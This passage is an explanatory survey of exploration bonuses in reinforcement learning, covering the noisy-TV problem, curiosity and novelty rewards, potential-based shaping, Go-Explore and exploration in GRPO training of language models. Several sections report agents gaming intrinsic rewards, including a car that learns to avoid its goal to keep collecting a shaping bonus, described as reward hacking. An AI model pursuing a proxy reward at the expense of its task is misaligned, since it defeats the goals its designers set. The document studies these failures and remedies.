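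Cutting β to a quarter of its value would reduce the value of the television to 0.5, but it would also cut the bonus for every real discovery to a quarter. The comparison with the task reward also matters only once the agent has found the goal. Until then, the agent is choosing between the television's bonus, which stays the same, and other bonuses, which fade as the model learns.

RND's bonus would fade for a television with a few fixed channels, but not for a screen of white noise, on which every image is new. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tests this in a maze where the agent carries the television and can watch it at any time. RND gave its largest bonuses for the noise.

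However, the television can do only modest harm to task performance. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested an agent with RND against an agent trained to reach a given goal. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the television's room. The television reduced the RND agent's success rate by about 11 percent and the other agent's by about 8 percent.

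### Disagreement among models

Pathak and his co-authors train five models to predict the next state. The models start with different weights and learn from different random samples of the agent's experience. The bonus measures how much their predictions differ:

r_int = average over i of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where fᵢ is the prediction of model i and f̄ is the average prediction. If the models predict a lamp's brightness as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the bonus is 0.08. Once they have all learned the right answer, it is zero. For the light that flickers at random between +1 and −1, all five learn to predict 0, so the bonus again falls toward zero.

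The reward should depend on how much the models' predictions differ, rather than how much their errors differ. Pathak and his co-authors also tried rewarding the variance of the models' errors, and this did significantly worse. Two models can have equally large errors even when their predictions are different, so comparing their errors can miss the disagreement.

The disagreement bonus doesn't depend on the actual next state, so the system can compute it before the agent acts. Pathak and his co-authors used this to adjust the policy directly, without trial and error, though only for bonuses a short way ahead. A real robot arm learned to handle objects this way. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses disagreement to train an exploration policy with Dreamer, and finds that an ensemble of small models adds little computation.

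In Atari games with almost no randomness, disagreement mostly did as well as earlier bonuses or slightly better. The agent's attraction to noise fades only gradually, though. If each model averaged n samples of the random light, their disagreement would be roughly 1/n, which is enough to attract the agent early in training. Models can also agree because they share a weakness. Five models that are too simple to learn how a lock works may all settle on the same average prediction, which removes the agent's bonus for exploring the lock. This helps if the object is irrelevant to the task, but not if the agent must open the lock to reach its goal.

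### Distance from memory

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), by Nikolay Savinov and colleagues, rewards an agent for getting far away from what it has already seen, where distance means the number of steps between two observations. *A Short Survey On Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the procedure:

1. A network turns the current image into a short list of numbers.
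2. A second network compares this list with those in the agent's memory of the current episode and estimates whether the agent could get from one to the other within a set number of steps.
3. If the current image is too far from everything in memory, the agent receives a bonus and the system adds the image to memory.

A new television channel is one button press from the previous one, so it should earn no exploration bonus. Savinov and his co-authors report that their method avoids "couch-potato" behaviour and beats ICM in two sets of 3D environments.

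The second network has the difficult task of recognising that two unrelated pictures are one button press apart, even if it has never seen either. The bonus also rewards distance whether or not the agent learns anything from it. Because the memory covers only one episode, the agent can collect bonuses for visiting rooms it already knows perfectly.

### Removing the noise

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), by Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues, keeps prediction error as the bonus but subtracts the part that seems to be noise. One network predicts both the next state and how far off that prediction is likely to be. The bonus is

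r_int = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² − λ Σ(s, a)

where f is the predicted state, Σ is the predicted variance and λ sets how much of it to subtract. With λ = 1, the random light has an error of 1 and, once the network has learned how noisy it is, a predicted variance of 1, so it earns nothing. Before that, the network might predict a variance of only 0.2, and the light would earn 0.8.

The opposite mistake, treating something learnable as noise, is also possible. A lock with a complicated mechanism looks random to an agent that has not worked it out. If the network learns to expect large errors there, it subtracts the bonus that would have kept the agent trying. A single error is not enough to tell whether the cause is noise or the agent's ignorance.

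In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) remove the noise by having a network summarise, after each step, whatever was unpredictable about the outcome. The model then uses this summary to predict the outcome again. For the television, the summary could be the channel number. The model can learn which picture goes with each number, so its error disappears and so does the bonus.

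The summary must contain only noise. If it described the whole outcome, the model could copy the outcome from it and the agent would never get a bonus. Training therefore pushes the summary to be independent of the state and action that led to the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues added this to BYOL-Explore and ran tests that included games with "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out its new one. The method doesn't need to estimate how much noise there is, but it has to separate the noise from everything else, which is not obviously easier with complicated images.

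### Learning progress again

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to Schmidhuber's answer of 1991 and reward improvement in the model's predictions. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It uses two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

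r_int = expected log error before the update − log error now

If the mean squared error was 0.50 before the update and 0.25 after it, the bonus is ln 2, or about 0.69. The bonus for watching a noisy screen averages about zero from the start, so the agent doesn't have to learn how noisy the screen is first.

A drawback of the logarithm is that the agent can keep collecting bonuses for improving predictions that are already nearly perfect. Halving the error from 0.0002 to 0.0001 earns the same 0.69 as halving it from 0.50 to 0.25.

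Hou and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include independent Gaussian noise, the bonus is at least a constant times the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. This is weaker than what they say they prove, which is that the bonus rises and falls with information gain. With a constant of 1, for example, bonuses of 3 and 2 could go with information gains of 1 and 2, so the less informative experience could receive the larger bonus. The theorem also concerns a model's error over a whole dataset, whereas the agent receives a bonus for each step.

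The first experiment uses handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always leads to the same picture, and a picture of a 1 leads to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker's method took about 400 steps and temporarily gave the random digits a larger bonus. EDT, a 2025 method that rewards distance from memory as Savinov's does, gave them a larger bonus throughout.

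They then removed the usual rewards from a version of the car-in-a-valley task. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and see random numbers instead of its position and speed. The table gives the percentage of positions and speeds that six of the methods visited:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Distance from memory (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 |
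| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Error in inverse-model features (ICM) | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise reduced LPM's coverage least, but three of the other methods explored more than LPM without noise. LPM's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version could easily be chance, since there were only five runs and LPM's results varied by about 15 points. Hou and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, and developers tend to tune their own method best.

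LPM scored best in four of six Atari tests (three games, each with and without noise). In a 3D maze, it visited the most states with noise and slightly fewer than EDT without it. This is reasonable evidence that LPM handles noise well, but an agent in a predictable environment may do better with an older bonus.

### People and a random region

Hou and colleagues motivate their method with a study suggesting that people track their own learning progress as they explore. If people explored only to make learning progress, they would soon tire of pure randomness. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*.

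Participants moved between images on a screen by choosing one of three buttons. Six images formed a path to a goal, and two were traps. From the fourth image on the path, one button led to one of 50 other images at random. From each of those, one button led back to the path and the other two led to another random image. These 50 images never contained a reward.

The participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers made two of them so hard to find that everyone could be expected to find only the remaining one, whose value varied between participants. Those who found the 2-franc goal had a good reason to look for more, unlike those who had already found the most valuable goal.

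Of the 57 people analysed, those with the 2-franc goal spent the most time in the random region, and their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some people who had already found 4 francs also kept exploring the region. When the participants drew a map afterwards, at least 75 percent of them correctly drew each link on the path from the traps to the last image before the goal, so they weren't simply lost.

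Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four models of these choices. Each combined the reward in francs with a different reason to explore: novelty, surprise, information gain, or optimism about actions not yet tried. People's behavior in the random region distinguishes between the models. Once a person knows that a button leads to a random image, pressing it again yields little information. But every press still produces about 5.6 bits of surprise (log₂ 50), and each of the 50 images stays novel because it appears rarely.

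Novelty-seeking fitted most participants best, and information gain came second. The novelty model predicted over 40 percent of individual choices in the first round and over 60 percent in the last, compared with 33 percent by chance.

People therefore seem susceptible to some version of the noisy-TV problem, though the experiment is closer to changing channels than to staring at static. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare it to scrolling through social media. They also warn that their model, which has about 30 parameters, may summarise people's choices without describing how they make them. The 2-franc group's persistence isn't clearly a mistake, because they had been promised better goals and couldn't rule out finding them in the random region. The behaviour of people who had already found 4 francs is stronger evidence, since more searching could not earn them a better reward.

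### The display and the alarm

Viteri and colleagues ask whether an intrinsic reward would lead to good exploration even if training found the policy that maximizes it. To answer this, they need a way to compare how much an agent finds out under two different policies.

They count policy A as exploring at least as well as policy B if a fixed procedure, using only A's history and some random numbers, can produce histories whose probabilities match those of B's histories to any desired accuracy. A can collect data for longer than B, but the same procedure has to work in every possible environment, with no input identifying the real one.

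They apply the test to a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

- In inspection mode, the machine immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then goes dark.
- In play mode, the display stays on. The agent's buttons control a digit, and a fair coin determines its colour.

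The agent knows exactly how the display works, and it can hear the alarm in both modes.

An agent that inspects loses no information, because its history records every sound from the alarm and the display can be simulated by applying its known rule and tossing coins. An agent that doesn't inspect can't reconstruct the alarm's behavior this way, since after any finite silence the alarm might still ring later or might never ring. Any procedure for deciding which is true can do no better than guess, with a worst-case error of 1/2. If the agent inspects with probability s, this error is (1 − s)/2, so only an agent that always inspects explores completely.

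Several intrinsic rewards nevertheless favour the display:

- **Counts.** The machine has four possible signals, and the dark display always gives the same one. With a bonus of 1/√n for the nth appearance of a signal, an inspecting agent earns at most about 20 over 100 observations, while a playing agent that keeps two other signals coming earns about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest total chooses play when the total covers at least 64 steps.
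- **Surprise.** The random colour brings 1 bit of surprise each time the display changes, forever. Policies that maximise surprise choose play at every discount factor between 0 and 1.
- **Empowerment.** Control over the digit is worth 1 bit whenever the display is active, and a dark display gives no control.

The loss depends partly on requiring the procedure to work in every possible environment. Viteri and colleagues suppose the agent initially thinks there is an even chance that the alarm never rings, with longer delays less and less likely. After ten silent checks, a playing agent would put the chance of a later ring at 1 in 1,025, so for most purposes it would know the answer. But a patient agent rewarded for surprise would still choose play even if switching on the display silenced the alarm and kept the agent from learning anything about it, because the display would eventually bring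 more surprise than any answer about the alarm.

### When learning slowly pays more

An agent rewarded for changes in its beliefs about the alarm gets no reward from watching the display, since random colours don't change those beliefs. But it matters how the designer measures the change. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, the agent doesn't know the values of four bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can either see all four at once or see three of them one at a time and never see the fourth.

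Let q be the agent's old probability for one of the 16 combinations and p the new one. The undiscounted totals are then:

| Reward for each change in beliefs | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, Σ p log₂(p/q) | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change, Σ (p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change, Σ \|p − q\| | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger change, Σ (√p − √q)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |

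The last two rewards are higher for the option that teaches the agent less. On the absolute measure, each bit learned separately changes beliefs by 1, so three bits total 3, but learning four together changes them by only 1.88 because no single change can exceed 2. An agent given either reward gains by splitting its learning into small steps, and here it gains enough to choose three bits over four. Information gain avoids this flaw because bits add up to the same total whether the agent learns them together or separately.

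Viteri and colleagues prove that a strictly better explorer always has higher undiscounted total information gain if the possible environments, actions and observations are finite in number and the agent gives each environment a nonzero initial probability. If some policy explores completely, the policies with the most information gain are exactly those that explore completely.

The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many environments, as with the alarm, whose delay has no upper limit. The agent begins with 2 bits of uncertainty about when, if ever, the alarm will ring. Inspection removes 1 bit immediately on average, but a playing agent eventually gains the same 2 bits by listening, so the undiscounted totals are equal. With any discounting, inspection has the higher total.

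Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always ranks a better explorer higher, even with infinitely many environments. It directly measures how well a policy's history can stand in for the histories of other policies, but no general algorithm can compute it. Their theorems concern policies that are already optimal for a given reward, so they don't show whether training would find such policies.

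Rewarding information gain also does not account for the harm an agent may suffer while learning. *From Curiosity to Competence* describes a grid with patches of slippery ice next to lava. The agent rewarded for information gain explored the most, but it often died because it kept stepping onto the ice to learn where it would slide. An agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards gave more discoveries per death. Caron and colleagues prove that such information bonuses eventually vanish, but the agent can die many times before then.

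A new kind of bonus can also create a new version of the noisy-TV problem. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for errors in its predictions of future reward. A noisy screen would not directly distract this agent. According to the paper, however, random rewards might, much as a slot machine would, because the agent's errors persist after it has learned the average reward. None of these failures requires a fault in training. Designers reward prediction error, novelty or changes in belief because these usually accompany learning, but an agent that maximises such a reward will collect it just as readily where there is little or nothing to learn.

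## 2019–2025: keeping the bonus from distorting the task

Even a bonus that rewards real learning changes the training objective, so the policy that earns the most total reward may not be the one that earns the most task reward. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, show this with the car in the valley. In their version, the car loses a point for every step until it reaches a flag. When they added a reward for distance from the lowest point of the valley, the car climbed higher early in training. Later it learned to avoid the flag because staying in the valley brought more bonus, a behavior known as reward hacking.

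### Sixty games instead of one

For years it was hard to tell how much bonuses cost or gained, because researchers tested each one with a different learning algorithm and mostly on Montezuma's Revenge. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, gave several bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. They trained it on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each, after tuning the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was customary. They also trained Rainbow with epsilon-greedy alone and with NoisyNets, which explores by adding random noise to the network's weights and uses no bonus. The table gives final scores on eight of the games, of which the first five are hard to explore and the last three easy:

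| Game | Epsilon-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 18,773 | 14,856 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
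| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

Every bonus helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but none did consistently better than epsilon-greedy on the other hard games. Over all 60 games, RND finished above epsilon-greedy on 25 and below it on 34, though many of the differences were small. Only NoisyNets did better than epsilon-greedy across the whole suite.

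Taïga and colleagues tested whether the choice of tuning games or the length of training could explain the bonuses' poor performance. Tuning pseudo-counts and RND on five easier games did not change the overall result, and neither did training for a billion frames, although RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge.

One explanation is that Rainbow makes the bonus redundant. It stores past experience and replays the most instructive moments more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus to send it back to the same place. The learning algorithm does matter a great deal. On Private Eye, Rainbow with epsilon-greedy had a tenth as much experience as Burda and colleagues' agent with RND but scored three times as high.

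The other explanation is that the bonus distorts the task. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues suggest that NoisyNets holds up on easy games because it optimises the true reward and not a proxy. Neither version separates the two explanations, which would require training a second policy on the same experience without the bonus. In the earlier version, they also note that their RND agent lacks other techniques that were critical to the original agent's performance. The results are therefore strong evidence against simply adding a bonus to a good agent's reward, but weaker evidence against the complete RND agent.

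### Returning before exploring

Novelty can also guide where an agent searches without entering the final policy's reward. Go-Explore works this way, although its designers were addressing other failures of exploration bonuses. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) calls one of these failures detachment. For example, an agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the west maze, then wander into the east one and explore all of it. By then it has used up the bonuses along the path to the unexplored half of the west maze, so nothing leads it back, and its network has probably forgotten the way.

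The other failure is called derailment. An agent with a bonus still relies on random actions to discover new things, and those actions can stop it from getting back to a promising place. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being random, the agent has only about a 5 percent chance of completing a precise 300-step route without a random action.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It shrinks each frame to a tiny grey image, in one version just 11 by 8 pixels, and treats frames that then look the same as one "cell". It repeats four steps:

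1. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those that seem promising, for example because it has rarely visited them.
2. It returns to that cell by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. It takes random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive with the route that led to them, and replaces an old route if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

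Go-Explore's search produces a list of actions that works only if the game behaves exactly as before. Go-Explore therefore uses its best routes as demonstrations to train a network to score well even when the game sometimes repeats an action at random. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,954 on Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored nothing under these conditions. Both scores are above the human average.

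Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. It soon found ways to reach all four shelves. An agent with a count-based bonus never found a reward, even with 50 times as much experience. Both methods divided the world into the same cells, so the cells don't explain the difference. But only Go-Explore could jump back to saved states, which a real robot can't do.

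In a later version of Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues trained a network to return to chosen cells by playing the game. This version averaged a score of 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge. However, it defined cells by the room, the player's position and the keys held, which the researchers chose because they matter in that game.

### One network, many bonus weights

*Never Give Up* (2020) separates exploring from performing without an archive of saved states. It trains a family of policies in one network, each with its own weight β on the intrinsic reward. One policy has β = 0, so it maximises only the extrinsic reward. If a left turn earns 1 point and a right turn earns no points but an intrinsic reward of 4, a policy with β = 0.3 goes right, because 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 is more than 1, while the policy with β = 0 goes left. The exploring policies find distant rewards, and the policy with β = 0 can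 learn from their experience how to collect them.

The intrinsic reward combines novelty over the agent's whole life with novelty within the current episode. The episodic part resets each episode, so the exploring policies keep revisiting everything they can control. In a single policy, this recurring bonus would cause the kind of persistent distortion that Caron and colleagues warn about. Here it leaves the objective of the β = 0 policy unchanged. However, the exploring and performing policies are only partly separate, because they share the same network weights.

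Agent57, a successor from the same year, adds a controller that learns which policies in the family to run. It beat the human benchmark on all the Atari games at about the same time as Go-Explore, as Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge, but Agent57 did so on an easier, mostly deterministic version of the test.

### Fading or limiting the bonus

A simpler remedy is to shrink β during training. In the earlier example, a television gave a bonus of 0.02 per step and kept the agent from a reward of 1 that was 100 steps away. The trip becomes worthwhile once β falls below about 29 percent of its starting value. If β halves every million steps, this takes about 1.8 million steps. But the designer has to choose the schedule without knowing when the agent will find the goal. If the bonus fades too early, the agent has only epsilon-greedy or a similar method left for exploring. Fading it too late wastes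 training time.

Caron and colleagues point out that a weighted bonus can also be seen as the solution to a constrained problem, which is to earn as much task reward as possible while doing at least a set amount of exploring. The method EIPO reverses this and limits exploration by its cost to the task. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) describes two policies that train in alternation. One maximises task reward plus bonus, and the other maximises task reward alone. The first policy's objective amounts to

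task reward + bonus − α × (shortfall in task reward compared with the task-only policy)

Suppose the task-only policy earns 10. A curious policy that earns 8 from the task and 5 in bonuses has a total of 13, while a restrained one that earns 10 and 2 has a total of 12. With α = 0, training favours the curious policy. With α = 1, the curious policy loses 2 for its shortfall on the task and scores 11, so training favours the restrained one. EIPO adjusts α during training, so nobody has to guess when exploration will stop being useful.

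The comparison is less informative when the task-only policy is poor. Early in a task with sparse rewards, that policy may earn nothing, so any amount of exploration satisfies the constraint. This helps at first because the agent has no task reward to lose. But if the task-only policy later converges on a poor solution, matching its performance does not show that the bonus has stopped interfering.

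### A bonus that cancels out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of extra reward never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which says how desirable it is to be there. Moving from s to s′ then earns

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a discounted total of

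[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The γφ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γφ(s₁) from the second, the γ²φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one from the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

If the potential is bounded and the agent runs forever, the first of these shrinks to zero, leaving −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

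Suppose a designer gives the television a potential of 2 and everything else a potential of 0, with γ = 0.99. The agent receives a bonus of 1.98 for walking up to the television. Each further step in front of it brings a penalty of 0.02, since 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02. If the agent stays there forever, these penalties have a discounted total of 1.98. If it walks away at once, it loses the same discounted amount in one step. The discounted bonuses and penalties therefore sum to zero in both cases.

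Ordinary curiosity rewards don't work like this, because they never subtract reward. An agent with a count-based bonus that walks round a circle of rooms collects a bonus in every room and returns to its starting point with a net gain. The bonus also shrinks as the counts rise, so the same step earns different amounts at different times, which no fixed potential for each state can produce. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that any extra reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy in at least one environment. It may do no harm in many others, but the designer can't be sure of this without knowing the environment.

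### Potentials for what the agent has learned

Lidayan and colleagues extend the theorem by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history h, and so on what it has learned as well as where it is:

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

One possible potential is the negative entropy of the agent's beliefs, which rises as the agent becomes more certain. With γ = 1, the bonus is then the reduction in uncertainty that Caron and colleagues call information gain.

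Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent is unsure about one yes-or-no question, giving it an entropy of 1 bit and a potential of −1. If it settles the question on its first step, it receives a bonus of 1 and nothing after that. If it never settles the question, it receives 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step, which also adds up to a discounted total of 1. The bonus therefore gives a perfect planner no extra reason to find the answer. It can help only an agent that learns gradually or looks too few steps ahead, by rewarding the agent immediately after a discovery.

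Lidayan and colleagues prove that bonuses of this form are the only ones that always leave the Bayes-optimal learning strategy unchanged. Under that strategy, the agent explores only as much as the expected task reward justifies. The theorem applies to meta-learning, in which the training system searches for a good way of learning across many environments.

In ordinary training, the system looks for a good policy in one environment and carries its record of experience from each episode to the next. The sum over an episode then still includes the potential at the end of the episode, which the policy can influence. A second theorem covers this case if the potential is bounded and never falls. Such a potential must eventually stop rising noticeably, and from then on the bonus can give a worse policy only a negligible advantage. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes.

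They illustrate it with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and γ is 0.9. The bonus for trying a new lever is always 0.9 higher than for pulling an old one. Once the agent has tried them all, the bonus is −10 whichever lever it pulls, so it no longer affects the choice. A DQN agent with this bonus tried more levers on average than one without it and still settled on the rewarding lever. When the researchers instead rewarded variety in the last ten pulls, the agent kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

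The same approach fixed the problem with the car in the valley. An ordinary potential based on the car's current distance from the lowest point neither helped nor hurt, possibly because the car lost the bonus each time it rolled back downhill. With a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far, the car could roll back without losing the bonus. It learned to reach the flag sooner than without a bonus and did not learn to avoid it.

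Prediction error is harder to convert because it can rise as well as fall. Lidayan and colleagues propose splitting it into two potentials. The first is an ordinary potential that uses a fixed model's error in each state, which attracts the agent to unfamiliar places but doesn't reward it for staying. The second is a potential for knowledge that uses the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching a noisy television can't raise that accuracy forever. The system can replace the fixed model and the examples between episodes so that the agent doesn't run out of things to explore. This looks sound in principle, but their experiments are small, and someone still has to choose examples that represent what is worth learning.

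### Exploring without any bonus

A bonus may not be necessary if the agent trains on many tasks. RL², which Yan Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses a recurrent network, one that carries information from each step to the next. The network keeps its memory across several attempts at the same task and clears it before starting a new task. Training maximises the total reward across these attempts.

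The earlier slot machine example shows why this can produce exploration. With two pulls, trying the uncertain arm first earned more on average than always pulling the known one. If training consists of many such pairs of arms, training on the task reward alone therefore favours a network that explores. With only one pull per pair, it would favour a network that pulls the known arm.

Lidayan and colleagues trained a recurrent network on pairs of arms that pay out with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, in random order, with ten pulls per pair. Without a bonus, the network tried both arms too often at first and gradually learned to do so less. They then rewarded it for the number of times it had pulled the first arm to pay out. It learned to stick with that arm even when it was the bad one and had paid out by luck. When they used the same number as a potential, the network learned faster than without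 a bonus and still reached the best strategy.

This is a limited test of learned exploration. The network can learn that there is always one good arm and one bad arm, so pulling either is equally informative, and it never has to give up reward for information. DeepMind's AdA (2023) is a more demanding case. It trained on a huge variety of simulated 3D tasks, and in a new task it experiments in its first attempts and applies the results to later ones.

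### What the guarantees leave open

The theorems on shaping describe the policy that earns the most reward, but training a neural network rarely finds that policy. A potential-based bonus is useful while the agent is still far from the best policy, and during that time it makes the agent more likely to approach new things, as any other bonus would. The theorems do not establish whether later training removes a habit learned this way.

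More than one policy can also be optimal in training. After thousands of episodes with the same 100 levers, two networks may both pull the rewarded lever every time. In a room with unfamiliar levers, one might try each in turn while the other pulls the one where the rewarded lever used to be. Both earned the same reward in training, so a guarantee about that reward applies equally to both.

Even without a bonus, if exploring nearly always helps in the training tasks, a network could learn to explore whenever something is new rather than only when exploring is useful. These strategies would produce the same behavior until the network met a case where the information was useless, such as an untried arm on the last pull of a bandit task.

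## 2024–2026: exploration rewards in training language models

A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more knowledge than an Atari agent because it has learned to predict enormous amounts of text. It can solve many problems at least occasionally, whereas a random player almost never gets out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Exploration is still a problem because reinforcement learning can reduce the number of approaches the model tries.

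### Learning from checkable answers

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, with the model as the policy, the prompt plus the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. Adding a given token to a given text always leads to the same next state, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. The reward usually comes only at the end, when a program compares the final answer with the known one in mathematics, or runs tests on the code in programming. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, made this kind of training popular.

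A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer receives a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and two answers in a group of six are correct, those two each have an advantage of 1.41 and the other four −0.71. If all six are correct or all six are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time gets all six answers wrong in 94 percent of groups.

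This also helps explain why models settle on a few styles of solution. Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra 30 percent of the time and with a diagram 3 percent of the time. About 88 percent of groups will include an algebra solution, and 17 percent will include a diagram solution. Both earn the same reward, but training reinforces algebra much more often, and diagram solutions may eventually disappear.

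### Entropy collapse and pass@k

The narrowing is visible in the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which falls as the model comes to favour one token over the others. A sharp fall early in training is called entropy collapse. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports it in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained with GRPO.

Dai and colleagues point out that rewarding entropy directly, the obvious remedy, doesn't penalise confident mistakes, because entropy depends on all the available tokens rather than on the one the model picks. Low entropy also isn't always bad, since a model that has learned the right answer should be confident.

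A more direct measure of narrowing is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2 percent of the time. Across the two problems, its pass@1 is 26 percent and its pass@100 is 93 percent. If training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90 percent and cuts its success rate on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 percent but pass@100 falls to 50 percent.

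Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, found this pattern in Qwen-2.5-7B, where GRPO raised pass@k for small k and lowered it for large k. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, report another case with Llama-3.1-8B, trained to write database queries. On a set of databases not used in training, its accuracy with a single answer rose from 69.0 to 74.7 percent, while pass@16 fell from 94.6 to 82.9 percent.

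This loss does not always occur. In mathematics, GRPO raised the average pass@k of Zhang and colleagues' model across six tests from 60.5 to 65.8 percent. The model's pass@256 fell on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only from 53.3 to 50.0 percent, a difference of one problem out of 30.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only "sharpens" it, making solutions it could already produce more likely. Tuyls and colleagues cite growing evidence of sharpening, but say that changing the algorithm and choosing training problems carefully can reduce it. In their own test on mathematics problems, the original model assigned higher probabilities to the GRPO-trained model's answers than to its own.

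Pass@k is weak evidence about ability when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. "Ability" can also mean solving a problem occasionally or solving it reliably. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 10, the original model could already solve it occasionally, but not reliably. A fall in pass@k shows that training has made some correct solutions rarer, but it doesn't show that training added nothing.

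### Rewarding unusual answers

Several groups have tried to stop the narrowing with exploration bonuses. Dai and colleagues first tried counting how often the model produced each kind of answer. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar embeddings. Most answers fell into the same few groups, so the counts were of little use.

They then used the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote:

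B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | q, earlier tokens)

Here q is the problem, T is the number of tokens in the answer and π is the probability of each token oₜ. B is the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity. If every token had a probability of 0.9, B is 0.11, and if every token had a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the ordinary reward, α scales the bonus, κ limits it and ω is a weight that shrinks during training.

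Suppose r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, ω and α are 1, and κ is 4. A correct answer then earns 1.11 if it is familiar (B = 0.11) and 1.25 if it is unusual (B = 0.69). A wrong answer earns −0.89 if the model was confident and −0.75 if it wasn't, so confident mistakes are penalized most. The limit on the bonus, 0.25 in this example, matters because gibberish is also improbable. With an average token probability of 0.01, B would be 4.6, and a gibberish answer would earn 3.6 without the limit.

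As a side effect, the bonus kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Under plain GRPO, this difference existed at first but disappeared during training.

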